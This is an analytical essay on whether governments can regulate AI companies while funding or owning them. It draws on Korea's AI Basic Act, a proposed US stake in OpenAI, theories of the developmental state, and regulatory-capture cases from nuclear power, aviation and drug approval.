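Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, aims to promote the industry as well as regulate it. According to 이 (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, companies must tell people when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI and label AI-generated material. High-impact systems are those that could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights, for example in lending, hiring or medicine, and they carry stricter duties. A company that is unsure whether its system counts can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for an official ruling.

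The same ministry therefore runs the contest and plans to buy the shares, while also interpreting and enforcing the law. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research until he joined the government in 2025, and LG stayed in the contest in August with the lowest index score of the four teams. But Carpenter and Moss warn against diagnosing capture from suspicious circumstances like these, and Naver lost its place even though a former Naver executive was the president's senior AI adviser at the time.

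Under the Act, the ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Amazon's cloud business considers this emphasis on guidance over punishment a useful example for other countries. Losing one round of chips would cost a contestant more than 1,300 times the maximum fine. The ministry therefore has far more power over these firms as a funder than as a regulator, and it could use that power for safety. In August, however, safety was not one of the three headings on which it scored the teams, though the experts may have considered it.

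The government can attach conditions to its funding. *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) describes an October amendment that requires training data produced in state projects to go to a public hub that others can use.

Companies are struggling to understand what the Act requires. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. One dispute concerns systems that a company uses only internally. 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, reports that a business federation asked for 19 changes to the law and complained that such systems face the same rules as products for customers. In 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, the lawyer Kang Ji-won worries instead that a bank screening loan applicants with its own AI might argue that it provides loans rather than AI, and so need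 not tell applicants that it uses AI.

Frontier risks get less attention. Rules under the Act require developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that few models reach. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, because its sponsors think the present law handles them inadequately. Others would loosen labelling duties to help the industry. The ministry that applies the Act has a financial stake in the industry's success.

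### A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI

The American discussion has gone in a similar direction for different reasons. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The government would pay no cash and would hold the shares through a new public wealth vehicle. OpenAI first raised the idea more than a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), and President Trump said in June that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing".

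The talks about a government stake in OpenAI were at a very early stage, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI presented the stake as a way to give the public a share of AI's profits and hoped other laboratories would do the same. Some investors thought it was a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. The timing was awkward because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

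The proposal would do little to build the government's expertise. Shares entitle their owner to part of the profits, but not to inspect a model or see its test results. For example, Intel announced in August 2025 that the government's 9.9 per cent stake in the chip-maker would be passive, with no seat on the board and no special rights to information. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, so the public had made money without officials necessarily learning anything about how Intel makes chips. A stake in an AI company could come with inspection rights, but officials would then be learning from those rights rather than from the shares, and Congress could create the same rights without the government owning any shares.

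### Would an owner go easy on its own firm?

Axios wrote that the stake would give the government a "vested interest" in decisions about limiting OpenAI's models. If delaying a release reduced the company's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent holding would lose about $4.3 billion. Millions of voters might notice that loss if households held the shares through public accounts. A stake in OpenAI alone would also give officials a reason to treat its competitors more harshly. Equal stakes in every laboratory would remove that reason, but would make the government a little less willing to restrain any of them.

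There is some evidence that governments enforce rules less strictly against public bodies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how public and private facilities in the United States complied with clean air and drinking water laws. Public facilities violated the laws more often and were less likely to be penalized. But these facilities were wholly public, and they often had few ways to pay a fine other than charging local residents. A small, passive stake in a rich company would tie a government to that company much less closely.

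A defender of state ownership can also argue that the government already has a financial interest in AI firms. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, so Washington stands to gain far more from OpenAI's future profits through tax than through a 5 per cent holding. Unlike other shareholders, a government also has to deal with the consequences of a disaster. These are fair points, but tax revenue is spread across the whole economy and arrives years later, whereas anyone can check a firm's share price the morning after a regulator's decision.

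The usual remedy is to separate the state's roles as owner and regulator, as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has long advised. Korea could leave the contest and the shares with the science ministry and give enforcement to another body, perhaps its Personal Information Protection Commission. But the people who learn most from building models would then work for the owner, so the regulator would need some of those staff and a legal right to their test results.

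## Whether a theory of industrial growth can explain safety regulation

Evans rated the custodian role poorly because states that relied on it built weaker computer industries. Regulating frontier AI is largely a custodian's job, and a regulator can do it well even if doing so slows the industry's growth.

Evans's custodians in Brazil and India were also controlling access to a market, not protecting public safety. Their poor record is therefore weak evidence against safety regulation. Korea's good record likewise does little to support any particular way of regulating safety.

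Some of the theory probably applies to safety regulation too, because it concerns how organisations work in general. Merit recruitment and long careers should help officials in any task, and standing channels to firms carry information whether officials want to promote growth or regulate safety.

Two other parts of the theory apply less well to AI safety. Korean officials and Samsung both wanted Samsung to sell chips abroad, so a firm that admitted a technical problem might get help with it, whereas an AI firm that admits its safeguards don't work might face a ban. Safety also has no measure as clear as Korea's export figures.

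### Merit recruitment and growth in 35 countries

Evans later tested the part of the theory about bureaucracy. *Bureaucracy and Growth* (Evans and Rauch 1999) compared 35 developing countries from 1970 to 1990. Earlier researchers had relied on ratings that consultants sold to investors, but a consultant who knows that an economy is booming may rate its officials highly for that reason. Evans and Rauch instead asked 126 experts on the countries' bureaucracies descriptive questions, such as what share of senior officials had entered by examination, how long they stayed, how far they could expect to rise and how their pay compared with private managers'. Most questions were about the few agencies with the most power over economic policy.

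The Weberianness Scale consisted of ten items, each sorted into two or three grades. Kenya scored 1, Zaire 4, Brazil 7.6, India 10, Korea 13 and Singapore 13.5.

Among countries with similar income and schooling in 1965, each extra point on the scale was associated with about 16 percentage points more growth in income per head over the two decades. The table gives the same relationship in standardised form, so a figure of 0.62 means that a country one standard deviation higher on the scale had growth 0.62 standard deviations higher.

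| What the calculation allows for | Standardised effect of the score on growth |
|---|---|
| Income and schooling in 1965 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus being in Latin America | 0.54 |
| The same, plus being in sub-Saharan Africa | 0.60 |
| The same, plus being one of four East Asian economies | 0.25 |

The last row matters most because much of the relationship depends on Hong Kong, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, which had both very Weberian bureaucracies and extraordinary growth. The effect of bureaucracy stayed statistically significant when Evans and Rauch controlled for these four alone, but not when they also controlled for Latin America or Africa. They argued that bureaucracy explains what economists had vaguely called an "East Asian effect". They may be right, but the four economies could have shared other advantages.

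The scale also leaves out ties to firms, so the study tests only half of embedded autonomy. A country even scores lower if its senior officials often move between government and private jobs, so the temporary "tours of duty" that OpenAI wants for AI researchers would lower an agency's score. Such an agency might know more about current models, but its staff would have less reason to care about their standing in government. Evans and Rauch also thought it might be enough for the most important agencies to have this structure. If so, a government could build one good AI regulator without first reforming its whole civil service.

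A later study with the same title, Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell's *Bureaucracy and Growth* (2020), is much less favourable. It called the statistical evidence from earlier studies "surprisingly thin". The study used new measures for countries across the world, some of which go back to 1789. The long record let the researchers test whether a country grew faster when its own bureaucracy became more Weberian, rather than compare countries such as Korea and Kenya, which differ in many other ways. The effects they found were usually positive but modest, and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They concluded that earlier comparisons between countries had "vastly overstated" the relationship. If there is an effect, it seems to work in the short term and to be stronger in recent decades, perhaps because production technologies have become more complex.

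This weakens the claim that merit-based bureaucracies make countries rich. It is less relevant to whether they regulate well, since growth depends on many things that officials don't control. Even researchers who study regulation tend to judge it by its effects on business. *Bureaucratic Structure, Regulatory Quality, and Entrepreneurship in a Comparative Perspective*, for instance, tests whether merit recruitment and job protection are related to regulatory quality and the rate of new business creation. A safety regulator that kept a dangerous product off the market could lower that rate.

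Hindsight can distort case studies. In Peck, Wright and Slez (2005), *Weekly Reading Interrogations #1*, a set of seminar notes on Evans's book, the geographer Jamie Peck suspected that Evans had interpreted each government's actions in light of how its economy later performed. Had Evans written ten years later, after the Asian financial crisis and India's outsourcing boom, he might have interpreted the same histories differently. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright defended Evans against a related charge, that the kind of state each country already had determined the outcome in advance. Wright pointed out that Korea in the 1950s seemed to be heading for government by favours until the military deliberately changed course. Hindsight could be even more misleading in studies of safety regulation, because a lax regulator looks competent until the first disaster.

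### Rival agencies and mutual hostages

India's score of 10 is puzzling, because its officials steered industry much less effectively than Korea's. The sociologist Vivek Chibber tried to explain the difference in *Locked in Place* (2003). Vidal's *Questions on Chibber's Locked in Place* summarises his view of state capacity as the ability to discipline both the state's own agencies and private firms. India's ministries had able people who followed the rules, but each ministry guarded its own jurisdiction, and the Planning Commission could not make them cooperate. Korea's Economic Planning Board could make ministries cooperate because it controlled the budget.

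Chibber also argued that Indian business leaders, who wanted subsidies without conditions, fought off state discipline soon after independence. Korean firms accepted conditions because their government was helping them break into export markets.

The first of these arguments mostly refines Evans's account, since Evans himself blamed some of Brazil's trouble on a fragmented state. It is clearly relevant to AI, where a commerce ministry, a security agency and a privacy regulator may each know something about the same model. But Korea's solution, a coordinating agency, would be risky for safety because such an agency settles disputes according to its own goal. The Economic Planning Board's goal was growth, and a similar body that wanted a national AI champion could easily overrule safety officials.

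The political scientist David Kang had a lower opinion of Korea's government. *Crony Capitalism* (2002), which compares Korea with the Philippines, argues that Korean politicians traded cheap credit for donations on a large scale, even in the years of fastest growth. In Kang's view, the damage was limited because the government and the conglomerates were "mutual hostages". Each could badly hurt the other but also depended on the other's survival, so neither could take too much. In the Philippines, one side usually had the upper hand and plundered the other.

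Evans can reply that officials still had to be good at their jobs. Kang partly agrees, because he thought President Park had kept the main economic ministries fairly professional while using others to reward supporters. They disagree about whether professional judgement or a standoff between government and business held favouritism in check. An outsider would find it hard to tell which one did so in a given country, because both can produce the same decisions for years. But a standoff ends when one side becomes stronger, however well the government recruits.

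A standoff also protects only the parties to it. Korean politicians and firms restrained each other because each would have borne the loss. But if a government needs a laboratory's models for defence and the laboratory needs the government's contracts, both may find it convenient to overlook a weak safeguard. Most of the harm could then fall on people who have no leverage over either.

### When firms outgrow the state

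Evans thought that Korea's balance between state and firms had been temporary anyway. Evans (1998), in *Alternativas al Estado desarrollista*, an essay drawn from the last chapter of his book, borrowed Marx's image of a ruling class that creates its own gravediggers. The Korean state had set out to build strong companies, and strong companies no longer needed it. In the early 1970s they depended on the government to channel foreign loans to them, but by the late 1980s they could borrow abroad directly. The combined sales of the ten largest conglomerates rose from 15 per cent of the country's gross national product in the mid-1970s to 67 per cent a decade later. (Sales count some goods more than once, so this overstates the firms' share of the economy, but the rise was still enormous.)

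The state also found it harder to recruit. By 1986 senior officials earned less than managers at large companies, and public service was losing its prestige. Evans feared a vicious circle in which able people stayed away, the government performed worse, and voters saw even less reason to pay officials well.

He attributed the state's early autonomy mainly to the weakness of Korean business after 35 years of colonial rule and a devastating war. Frontier AI firms have never been weak in that way. A government that starts regulating them now is in roughly the position of Korea's planners at the end of his account, facing rich companies and having to recruit staff while paying less than those companies do.

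But a custodian's leverage may last longer than a promoter's. A company with plenty of money can do without a government loan, but it still needs the government's permission if the law requires it. The company can lobby to change the law, though, and the pay gap hurts a regulator at least as much as it hurts a planning ministry.

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, offer an alternative framework that starts from power rather than from the organisation of the state. They object to treating states and AI companies as rivals in a zero-sum contest. They sort actions by who acts and by whether the other side ends up stronger or weaker, and look for the political, economic and technical means by which each effect occurs. They illustrate each combination with one case.

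| Who acts | The other side gains power | The other side loses power |
|---|---|---|
| State | The second Trump administration's deregulation and support for AI infrastructure | The EU's rules for online platforms and AI |
| Company | DeepSeek's role in Chinese surveillance and censorship | Foreign election interference through Meta's platforms |

The DeepSeek case is a warning that a company that helps a government watch its citizens increases state capacity in one sense but may leave the public worse off. Evans's theory is less helpful here because it mostly assumes that the state's goal, industrial growth, is good.

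Singh and Reuel do not examine what goes on inside governments, so their framework cannot explain why one regulator can refuse a firm and another cannot. They acknowledge that they have no measure of power and that their cases come from a few major powers, mostly between 2023 and 2025. They also leave out later countermoves. For example, a state that uses a company's surveillance tools may come to depend on the company.

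### Ties to people outside the industry

Neither the state nor the firms in these accounts necessarily serve anyone else's interests, and Evans wanted to rebuild embedded autonomy with ties to more of society. His first example was the Indian state of Kerala. Its income per head was about a third below the Indian average, but its infant mortality rate was about a third of that in the rest of the country. Evans attributed this to organised peasants and workers combined with a competent civil service, which the rest of India also had.

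Public pressure made officials do their jobs properly. Evans quoted a researcher who wrote that if a health centre was unstaffed for a few days, there would be a mass demonstration at the nearest government office. Land reform officials admitted that without popular pressure and public complaints about fraud, their work would have been slow and corrupt. But activists did not fully control officials, because much of the budget came from the central government and an official who bent the rules risked a transfer.

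Kerala's land reform also created a group that resisted further change. Tenants became small landowners, who then opposed the demands of labourers who still had no land. Evans concluded that a state should not tie itself to any single group.

In the 1970s, the Austrian state had ties to both unions and employers. The union federation represented about 60 per cent of workers, and a Joint Commission brought the two sides together to bargain over economic policy. Austria came through that decade's economic shocks with unemployment of about 2 per cent, although labour's share of national income fell. It also became hard to tell how autonomous the state was, since some observers thought the Joint Commission carried out government policy, while others saw only a bargain between interest groups. European integration later strained such national arrangements, but Evans's point was that a state's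 ties need not be to business alone.

In the seminar notes by Peck and colleagues, Wright asked what problem ties to labour would solve. Ties to business gave the developmental state information and help in solving problems, and it is not obvious that unions would have added to growth. The case for ties beyond business is stronger in safety regulation, because people outside the industry can report harms that a firm has missed or would rather not disclose, and can complain when the regulator does nothing.

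But Kerala's villagers could see whether the doctor had turned up, whereas hardly anyone can see whether a regulator has tested a model properly. Hospitals, banks and independent security researchers would be better able to judge than the general public, at least for the uses they know. Employees at the laboratories would know most, but many of them, unlike Kerala's labourers, own shares in the company they work for.

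### How much freedom a weak agency should have

In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama added another condition, which is how much freedom politicians give an agency to decide things for itself. An agency with no freedom has to follow detailed rules even when they make no sense, while one with too much can escape control altogether, as Japan's army did in the 1930s. Fukuyama argued that the best amount lies in between and depends on the agency's capacity. Politicians can safely give a lot of discretion to an agency full of well-trained professionals, but should give less to one that is less capable or corrupt. He offered this as a way of thinking about government and did not test it statistically.

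Fukuyama uses "autonomy" to mean independence from politicians, not from firms. The difference matters for a new AI regulator with few experts. If politicians stop directing it before it can form its own judgement, it may start following the firms' advice instead.

Fukuyama's argument is another reason to start such an agency on bright-line rules and wait until it has the staff before letting it judge whether a model is safe. However, good engineers may not want a job that consists of checking deadlines, so a government might have to grant the agency some discretion early to build the capacity that would justify it.

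### Failures that nobody sees

All of this assumes that someone can tell how well a regulator is doing. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that a capable government may make its performance harder to judge. The title refers to imperial China, where emperors had the final say but ministers who controlled the documents that reached them often held the real power. Niu worries that AI systems which select evidence and draft decisions will gain similar power over today's officials, and that efficient administrations will absorb failures before the public hears of them.

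To see whether the idea was plausible, Niu compared ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu measured capacity with a United Nations index of how well governments provide services online, and failure by whether the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported cases, had any entry for a country in a given year. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with about a 10-percentage-point lower chance of a recorded incident the following year. The index did not predict the number of recorded incidents per million people.

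This evidence is weak. The main result comes from 80 observations and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second calculation was significant at the 5 per cent level but could include only six of the countries. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the annual figures contain less information than the same number of yearly measurements would. A government can also run excellent online services without employing anyone who could test a frontier model.

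Niu acknowledges that even a much larger study of this kind could not show whether capable governments have fewer AI failures or just fewer that become public. Two scandals in countries with highly digitised governments show that failures can stay hidden. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically demanded repayments from welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both did harm for a long time before it was widely recognised. But both involved a government using its own systems against its own citizens, which is different from failing to regulate a private laboratory.

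Niu recommends that safety reviewers work separately from an AI system's developers and prove their independence with a record of the releases they delayed or blocked. A public regulator could publish a similar record with its reasons. Outsiders would still have to judge whether officials had refused the right models, so the record would be a poor substitute for Korea's export figures, but it would at least show that officials sometimes refused.

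## Whether close ties captured earlier safety regulators

Investigators have examined several safety regulators in detail after serious failures. Four cases resemble arrangements that people now propose for AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted the industry it regulated. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve much of the company's work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes fees from drug companies, but it has its own scientists and often turns down the companies' applications.

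### One commission with three jobs

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage a civilian industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that no single agency could combine these jobs successfully. They were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, so they had good access to its records and perhaps a reason to favor the separation.

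The AEC had expertise from its national laboratories, its experimental reactors and a panel of outside specialists who reviewed every application, but it did not always follow the panel's advice. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The panel found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there safely. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it granted a construction permit by three votes to one.

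The permit was "conditional", so the company still had to settle the safety questions before it could operate. One commissioner explained that waiting for the answers might delay a very important programme. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but the public was not harmed.

In response to the dispute, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered dividing the AEC. The committee's staff advised against this, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the panel's reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application.

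A more serious conflict arose as reactors grew larger. By the late 1960s, experts feared that a melted core could break through the containment building, so safety depended on emergency cooling. The AEC nevertheless moved money from research on existing reactors to the fast breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a simulated core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out of the broken pipe without reaching the core.

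A power reactor's core was 144 inches long and differed from the test core in other ways, so the test did not show that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, which was pressing it to license plants faster. The AEC then hastily issued interim rules in June 1971. Public hearings on the rules took 135 days and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about whether they were good enough.

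Industry probably had not captured the AEC in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which requires intent. In the 1950s many utilities were reluctant to build reactors. The AEC offered them research and free use of nuclear fuel for seven years, and Congress provided $500 million of accident insurance per reactor. In Evans's terms, the AEC was both a midwife, promoting the new industry, and a custodian, regulating it, and it usually treated promotion as more urgent. Its regulatory staff also imposed some requirements over the industry's protests, which a captured agency would have been less likely to do.

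### What changed when Congress split the AEC

President Gerald Ford signed the law dividing the AEC on 11 October 1974, and the agency's two successors began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation.

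Critics had long complained that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated the same industry it was supposed to promote. But President Nixon had asked Congress for a separate agency partly because he wanted nuclear plants licensed faster after the Arab oil embargo, so the reform was also meant to promote nuclear power.

The biggest change was that the NRC had final authority over safety, and nobody above its staff also had a duty to develop reactors. But it kept the AEC's licensing procedures and inherited its unresolved safety questions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, found that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing to put overall safety first. For example, NRC staff could label a problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license each plant without solving it.

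The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 began when a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Regulators and companies had concentrated on the danger of a large broken pipe. Similar small malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. An agency without close ties to any company could have failed to learn in the same way.

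After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up an office to analyse operating data, tightened operator training and expanded its resident inspector programme. No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since, though better management by the companies may deserve much of the credit.

The separation has also proved reversible. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The NRC still does not build or fund reactors, but Congress and the president again judge it partly by the growth of nuclear power.

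### What the Diet's commission found at Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. METI succeeded MITI, the ministry at the centre of Johnson's account of the developmental state.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up a commission that heard from 1,167 people and could demand documents. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), called the disaster "manmade" and traced it to collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

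From 2006, NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami as high as the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions. NISA neither recorded nor published its assessments, so nobody outside could object.

Earthquake protection followed a similar course. New guidelines came out in 2006, and NISA told operators to check their plants against them by June 2009. TEPCO decided on its own to postpone its deadline to January 2016. Its interim checks showed that many parts needed strengthening, but it had strengthened nothing in the three oldest reactors by the time of the earthquake.

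The commission's most striking evidence was that NISA told operators they need not plan for a long power failure because it was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification for that decision. NISA ignored several requests for this evidence, and the commission obtained it only by using its legal powers.

Measures against severe accidents had been largely voluntary since the early 1990s. When regulators began moving toward compulsory ones in 2010, the utilities' association lobbied hard to slow them down, because the utilities wanted to avoid lawsuits and costly changes to existing reactors. This case fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture much better than the AEC does, because the industry repeatedly and deliberately weakened regulation, and the public bore the risk.

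The commission blamed the capture partly on NISA's lack of expertise. This complicates the theory of embedded autonomy, because METI recruited through hard examinations and offered long careers, much as Weber recommended. But many of its officials were generalists who rotated between NISA and other parts of the ministry, and the utilities' engineers knew far more about reactors. Merit recruitment gave Japan capable officials but too few nuclear specialists, and the officials' careers depended on a ministry that wanted reactors to run.

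Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the commission, also blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience". That explanation is weaker, because the Onagawa plant had the same regulator and was closer to the centre of the earthquake, yet shut down safely. This was largely because Tohoku Electric had built it nearly 15 metres above sea level, while the four worst-hit reactors at Fukushima Daiichi stood at 10 metres. NISA had left a great deal to each company's judgement, and Tohoku Electric had been more cautious.

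### Japan's replacement regulator

The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry but is legally independent, and the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent. It absorbed a separate body of technical specialists in 2014. It broadcasts its main meetings, and its staff are in principle barred from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. It can also make old reactors meet new standards, which NISA had mostly left to voluntary action.

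The authority has used these powers. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai because it had missed the deadline for building an anti-terrorism facility. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because its owner could not rule out an active fault under it. It was the first such refusal under the new standards.

Old ties between regulators and METI persisted. In 2022 a citizens' group revealed that the authority's staff had privately discussed with METI officials how to let reactors run for more than 60 years. The commissioners approved the change in February 2023 by four votes to one, and the dissenter, a geologist, said that no new scientific knowledge required it. The meetings were the kind of unrecorded contact that the Diet's commission had wanted to end, though they do not prove that METI dictated the result.

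### How Boeing came to approve Boeing's work

American aviation regulators have used company employees to help check aircraft since the mid-twentieth century, because the government never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft itself. For decades the FAA chose these employees individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. In 2005 it created a system for authorising companies to select and manage these employees themselves. Boeing received this authority in 2009. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to work under it, supervised by an FAA office with just over 40 staff.

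By then, the FAA no longer had a formal conflict like the AEC's. Congress had removed its duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a crash in Florida raised doubts about the agency's priorities. But Congress and the industry still wanted faster certification and more delegation.

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012, when it was under pressure from a new Airbus model. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward and could push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. It therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

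According to a 2020 timeline by the transport department's inspector general, the FAA at first let Boeing's representatives approve 28 of the 87 plans that set out how Boeing would show that the 737 MAX met the rules. By November 2016 they could approve 79 of 91. The delegated work included the safety assessment that covered the flight-control software MCAS.

In March 2016, Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it could move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, and at low speed as well as high speed. The new version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the nose to the oncoming air. That same month, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA's training specialists to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed without knowing about the change.

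The FAA's test pilots had learned of the new version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the training specialists told the inspector general that they had not. Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents that described the change in detail. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments, so nobody could easily see what it meant as a whole.

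The Boeing employees who represented the FAA's interests might have kept the agency informed. The House transport committee's final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic, whereas Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

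### Two crashes and the 2020 reform

A faulty sensor signal set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing another 157.

Ignorance helps explain why the FAA certified the MAX, but not why the agency left it in service between the two crashes. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, MCAS might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault and judged that this would make flying safe enough while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and many others had.

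It is still unclear how much of the failure was deliberate. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists. But a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed either. If they were right, Boeing's own staff also understood only parts of the system.

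Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company representative individually and assign its own advisers to them. Managers may not interfere with representatives' work for the FAA or stop them from contacting it, and companies must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also review a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work on certain critical features.

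The act kept delegation, probably because the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to do the work itself. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing had reorganised its delegation system but that managers could still retaliate against representatives. Evaluators whom AI companies let into their offices, or pay for certification, could face similar pressure. The timing of tests is also a concern. The FAA's understanding of MCAS became badly wrong when Boeing changed the system during certification, and developers change AI models much more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

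### The FDA's own reviewers

Drug companies deal with the FDA for years before they can sell a new medicine. They discuss trial design with its staff, pay it fees and sometimes hire its former officials. But the FDA employs its own physicians, statisticians and other scientists, who reanalyse the trial data rather than rely on the company's summary. A new drug cannot go on sale until they are satisfied that it is safe and, since 1962, that it works.

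The FDA's most famous refusal came from Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer who received an application for the sedative thalidomide in September 1960. The manufacturer pressed repeatedly for approval, but Kelsey kept asking for better evidence. By the time the company withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

The FDA also routinely declines to approve drugs. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks et al., 2014) examined 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on the first attempt and had still not approved about a quarter by the end of the study period.

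Daniel Carpenter explained this willingness to refuse in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA that draws on archives, interviews and statistics. In his account, the agency's power rests largely on its reputation for expertise and for protecting patients. Its officials care what doctors, scientists, journalists, patients and members of Congress think of it. An official who approves a dangerous drug may face hearings and headlines, whereas patients harmed by the delay of a good drug are harder to identify. Companies also know they will need the agency's approval again, so they often do what it wants before it orders them to.

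Fear of damaging their reputation gives officials a reason to resist companies even if some close ties remain. Their resistance can be mistaken, since the same fear could keep useful drugs off the market. Concern for reputation can also push officials to approve drugs faster, as it did in the late 1980s when AIDS activists accused the FDA of letting people die while it waited for more evidence.

Carpenter has also shown how easily one can mistake expertise for capture. *Protection without Capture* (2004) mathematically models a regulator that learns about products and responds to political pressure, including from patients. In the model, larger companies and the first drugs for a disease can receive faster approval even though no company has bought or lobbied for special treatment. Shorter waits for big firms are therefore not enough to show that they control the agency.

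### Industry fees and approvals before a deadline

Drug reviews were slow in the 1980s, and companies and patients complained. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews and spend the money on more staff. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, whether or not the drug is approved, and fees provide about two-thirds of the budget for regulating human drugs. In return, the FDA promises to decide on most applications by a deadline, usually ten months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one. It negotiates these goals with the industry every five years before Congress renews the law.

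Reviews became much faster. Carpenter and three co-authors, in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), attributed this mostly to the extra staff and found little sign that the source of the money mattered. If so, Congress could have made reviews just as fast without fees by paying for the staff itself.

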